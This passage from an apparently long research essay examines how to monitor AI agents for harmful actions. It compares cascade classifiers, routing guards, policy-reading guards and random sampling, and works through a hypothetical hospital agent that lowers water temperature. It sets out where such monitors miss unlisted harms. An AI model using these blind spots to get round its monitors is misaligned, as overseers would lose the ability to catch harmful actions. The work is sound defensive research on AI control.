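But like the impact measures, the estimate falls to zero if none of the theories includes bacteria. A Scientist AI trained on the same data as the agent could still share its blind spots.

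Other objections are that the system might not stay without goals, and that people might not choose it. An operator who repeatedly asks a predictor what to do next, and does it, has built something that acts like an agent. Critics of goal-free AI have also long argued that agents would be more useful and would therefore outcompete it commercially. Gwern Branwen made a well-known version of this argument in 2016. Both objections have less force against a monitor, as Ngo's did against modules that only watch. A monitor would still have to be good enough and cheap enough for operators to use it.

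### Is advanced AI impossible to monitor?

*Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that neither people nor other AIs can reliably monitor advanced AI. But it defines monitorability narrowly, as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might display. A monitor that flags a harmful command when the agent issues it doesn't need this ability.

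His formal definition assigns each input a set of capabilities, and he treats the number of possible sets as a sign of how hard the task is. Fifty possible capabilities give 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. But a large number of possibilities doesn't rule out useful prediction. Weather forecasts are useful even though the next 50 days have just as many possible sequences of wet and dry days.

Yampolskiy also cites a result by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer can't always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. This rules out a monitor that works perfectly on every possible program, but not one that catches 95% of a particular agent's harmful actions. An operator can also refuse to run programs that are too hard to check.

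Yampolskiy's practical arguments are more persuasive. People react too slowly to follow an AI system in real time, though this is much less of a problem for automated monitors. Components that are safe individually can also interact in unforeseen ways. This affects both human and automated monitors, as the hospital shows, but it is a reason to expect some misses rather than to give up on monitoring. He evidently thinks imperfect monitoring is worth having, since he recommends an "AI observatory" that would pool data about how advanced systems behave.

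If nobody can foresee what advanced systems will be able to do, harm taxonomies are the most affected. Someone has to predict that an agent will one day run boilers before they can write a category for it. A general monitor can assess the command when the agent issues it, even if nobody predicted it.

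## How can special-purpose and general monitors be combined?

A general monitor can judge a command that nobody predicted, but running one on every command takes a lot of compute. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Operators can reduce this load by combining general models with written rules or modules that need less compute. The table compares three designs.

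| Design | How it works | What happens to an unlisted harm | How to add a new harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade | Cheap classifiers read everything and pass suspicious cases to a costlier model | It usually stops at the first stage | Retrain the first stage, and often the second |
| Routing | A dispatcher sends each case to the module for its domain | The dispatcher has nowhere to send it | Train a module and update the dispatcher |
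| Policy-reading | One guard applies written rules that arrive with each case | No rule covers it | Write a rule |

### Cascades

The cascade is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose cheap first layer quickly discarded most of the negative examples. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of cases, the average cost is:

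cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

Anthropic has used this design to reduce the compute needed for its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It withstood attacks better than the 2025 design but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller model, which uses about a third as much compute, in front of an updated version of the classifier. The smaller model passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair used about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger model on everything.

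The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which uses even less compute. The probe takes a weighted sum of the values a language model computes internally as it writes, and uses it to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the estimate is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores. The combination works better than either alone because a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

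| System | Compute added, relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, whereas a probe that refused everything it flagged would be unusable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

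The savings are well supported, but the improvement from 9 to 5 weaknesses per million is not. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system had the same rate of weaknesses as the two-stage cascade, they would still have found one or none about half the time. All the classifiers and target questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't cover any harm the designers hadn't listed.

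### Why unlisted harms stop at the first stage

A case has to pass both stages before a cascade can flag it:

recall = share of harmful cases that stage one escalates × share of those that stage two flags

If the first stage of a cascade escalates nothing, improving the second stage doesn't help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a safety report on an agent released in 2025, describes a first stage that checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the content with a taxonomy of biological threats. The first stage caught 96% of biology-related content in tests, and the second caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If both rates held for the same cases, the cascade would catch about 80% of the dangerous content.

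The hospital's 45°C command would probably not count as biology. If it did, the reasoning model would check the command for assistance with weapons or risky research and find neither.

Some cascades escalate cases whose first-stage scores fall in an uncertain band around the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) notes that widening this band raises costs and reduces misses. This helps with borderline examples of listed harms. But a band of 0.15 on either side of a 0.5 threshold starts at 0.35, and the highest score from the hospital's four modules was 0.06, so that case would not be escalated.

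### What random sampling can find

An operator can also send a random share of the unflagged traffic to a general monitor, as Anthropic does with some of its internal traffic. Suppose the general monitor reads 5% of cases and recognises 80% of the harmful ones it reads. The chance of catching any one harmful event is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If the same harm happens n times and the chances are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

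P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

| Times the harm happens | 5% sampled | 0.2% sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 34% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 87% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 15% |

Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring harms but poorly for stopping a single catastrophe. Even for a recurring harm, the first catch comes on average at the 25th event with 5% sampling and at the 625th with 0.2%.

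The 87% is probably too optimistic, because a monitor's misses aren't independent. A monitor that fails to connect 45°C with *Legionella* once will probably fail again. At the opposite extreme, the monitor always recognises 80% of the kinds of harm and never recognises the other 20%. The chance of discovery after 50 events is then 0.80 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) = 74%, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 80%.

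Random selection can still catch harmful commands that a first-stage classifier would repeatedly miss, even with a lower threshold. The classifier gives nearly identical commands nearly the same score, so if it misses a command involving one hospital's tank, it will miss similar commands at the next fifty hospitals. Random selection gives each command a separate chance of being reviewed.

A cascade could instead start with a small general model that judges whether an action might hurt anyone. The cascade would then no longer depend on a list, but the small model would need broad enough knowledge to recognize, for example, that hot water can be dangerous.

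### Routing

A router is meant to send each case to the right specialist. RouteGuard, described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), has five expert models covering agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router picks one or more experts, each selected expert lists the violations it finds in its own domain, and the system combines the lists. The router can also choose the "null route", in which case no expert reads the case and the system labels it safe.

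Routing fails when a harm falls in a domain the router doesn't recognise. The router is trained to send each conversation to the experts for the domains in which it contains a violation, and to send harmless conversations to the null route. It therefore has to recognise a harm before any expert checks for it. Some fine-tuned classifiers flag harms outside their own domain, but an expert with this ability can't help if the router doesn't select it. Running all five experts on every conversation would avoid this but use more compute.

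The benefit of routing was also small. Mo and colleagues measured how well each system named the type of harm, using an F1 score averaged over 15 categories. The largest RouteGuard scored 71.0, compared with 70.5 for the best single model trained on the same data. On two sources absent from training, RouteGuard's score fell to 30.4, compared with 28.9 for the best single model. These sources cover familiar content-moderation subjects, so even this drop is little evidence of how well RouteGuard would work in an entirely new domain.

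Sending the null route to a general monitor could fix this, but nearly all ordinary traffic takes that route. The operator would have to pay to run a general monitor on almost everything or go back to sampling.

Routing does make it easier to add a module. When Mo and colleagues introduced their five domains one at a time, they trained a new expert for each, left the old ones unchanged and retrained the router with 20% of the overall data. RouteGuard retained more of its performance on earlier domains than single models fine-tuned on each new domain in turn. However, the "emerging" threats in this test came with labelled examples, which would not be available for a real emerging threat.

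### Guards that read a policy

A policy-reading guard receives written rules along with each case, so an operator can cover a new harm by editing the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and some content and returns a judgement with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, and for operators with too few examples to train a classifier.

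Applying several policies at once is difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5's reasoning version at 43.2%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also uses small classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model reads, so, as in other cascades, the model never sees harmful content that the classifiers miss.

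*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in invented concepts so that prior knowledge doesn't help. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

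| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact agreement is a harsh standard, because a typical conversation breaks five to seven rules and a monitor needs to detect only one to raise an alarm. A real policy would also use ordinary words such as "bacteria", so the hospital's problem is easier than the last column and closer to the middle one. The rule that hot water must stay at 60°C has an exception for water the hospital disinfects, and a common mistake in the tests was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit. A guard might approve 45°C because a maintenance log mentions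 the disinfectant chlorine dioxide, even though the dosing pump is broken.

Judging one rule at a time helped the smaller model handle rules with exceptions, but somebody has to gather the relevant exceptions beforehand. The method also requires a separate call for each rule, and policies can be long. One test set described in *LPG* (2026) averages 13.8 rules per case, with a maximum of 91.

A guard can avoid reading every rule by first choosing which policies apply. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a small model to do this for agent trajectories. The model reads a short description of each policy in a library of about 30, requests the full text of up to five, and then judges the trajectory. Its average F1 on six benchmarks was 88.2, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.7 for AgentDoG, the best existing guard in the test. One of the six benchmarks contains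 only unsafe trajectories, so it can't measure false alarms.

Choosing a policy is another form of routing, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes the library contains an applicable policy. But a version trained without the selection step still averaged 85.8, compared with 58.5 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on more than 20,000 labelled trajectories. The guard may therefore catch some harms for which it has no policy, though we can't tell how many from these tests.

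An operator could add a catch-all rule, such as "flag any action that could injure somebody, even if no other rule covers it". This would turn the policy-reading guard into a general monitor, which would have to identify the risk from *Legionella* without a rule that mentions it.

### The repair loop

A general monitor can find a new harm, and special-purpose monitors that take less compute can then check every action for it. Suppose agents across many hospitals set hot-water tanks to dangerously low temperatures a total of five times a day. If the general monitor has a 4% chance of catching each event, it will take an average of 25 events, or five days, to discover the problem.

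| Step | What happens | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | The general monitor flags a sampled case | 5 |
| Confirm | People who know the field check that the harm is real | 2 |
| Write | They define the harm and its exceptions for a policy-reading guard | 1 |
| Train | Developers generate examples, train a module and test it | 30 |

If a policy-reading guard takes over after the third step, 40 tanks are already at the wrong temperature, compared with 190 if the operator has to wait for the module. The module can later replace the guard, since it is cheaper to run and may be more accurate.

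Each step can take longer than this. Confirmation requires the right expert, and in the 2026 incidents people dismissed or misjudged some correct alarms. Writing a definition also takes work. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the definition of harassment alone is over 300 lines long, and each rule is meant to settle a borderline case. A language model can generate training examples quickly, but the live trial of Anthropic's probe system alone took a month.

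OpenAI has a version of this loop for attacks that get past ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. Reports come from social media, paid outside testers and the company's own traffic. A team checks whether it can reproduce the attack and whether the safeguards missed it, then patches the system and updates the policy and the tests. OpenAI did not publish how long these steps take. Because the loop covers failures in one known domain, the team already has the experts it needs.

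The new monitor also checks only new commands, so the first 40 tanks would stay at 45°C unless the operator searched old records for the same change and told the affected hospitals. This search is easy once somebody has described the harm, if the records still exist.

### Which harms can wait?

The loop suits harms that happen often, do little damage each time and are easy to reverse. Click fraud, advertising spam and retry loops fit this description, as do overly broad file deletions if there are backups. A few dozen cases before the fix are a nuisance, but they give developers the examples they need.

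Detection of a slow harm can be delayed if the monitor recognises the cause and not just the result. Finding the 45°C command after eight days might still leave time to raise the temperature and flush the taps. If discovery depends on patients falling ill, the loop starts too late to prevent the harm. Sampling can also miss rare changes for a long time, even with a knowledgeable monitor. If one such change occurred each month, 5% sampling would take an average of 25 months to catch the first.

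The loop can't help with a single event that kills many people, destroys the only copy of something or starts a process that spreads by itself. The general monitor has to read actions that could cause such events before they run. If an operator can check 5% of actions and 2% are hard to undo, the monitor could read all of those and still sample about 3% of the rest. But a person or program has to sort the actions first, and a command that changes one temperature would probably go in the group that the monitor only samples.
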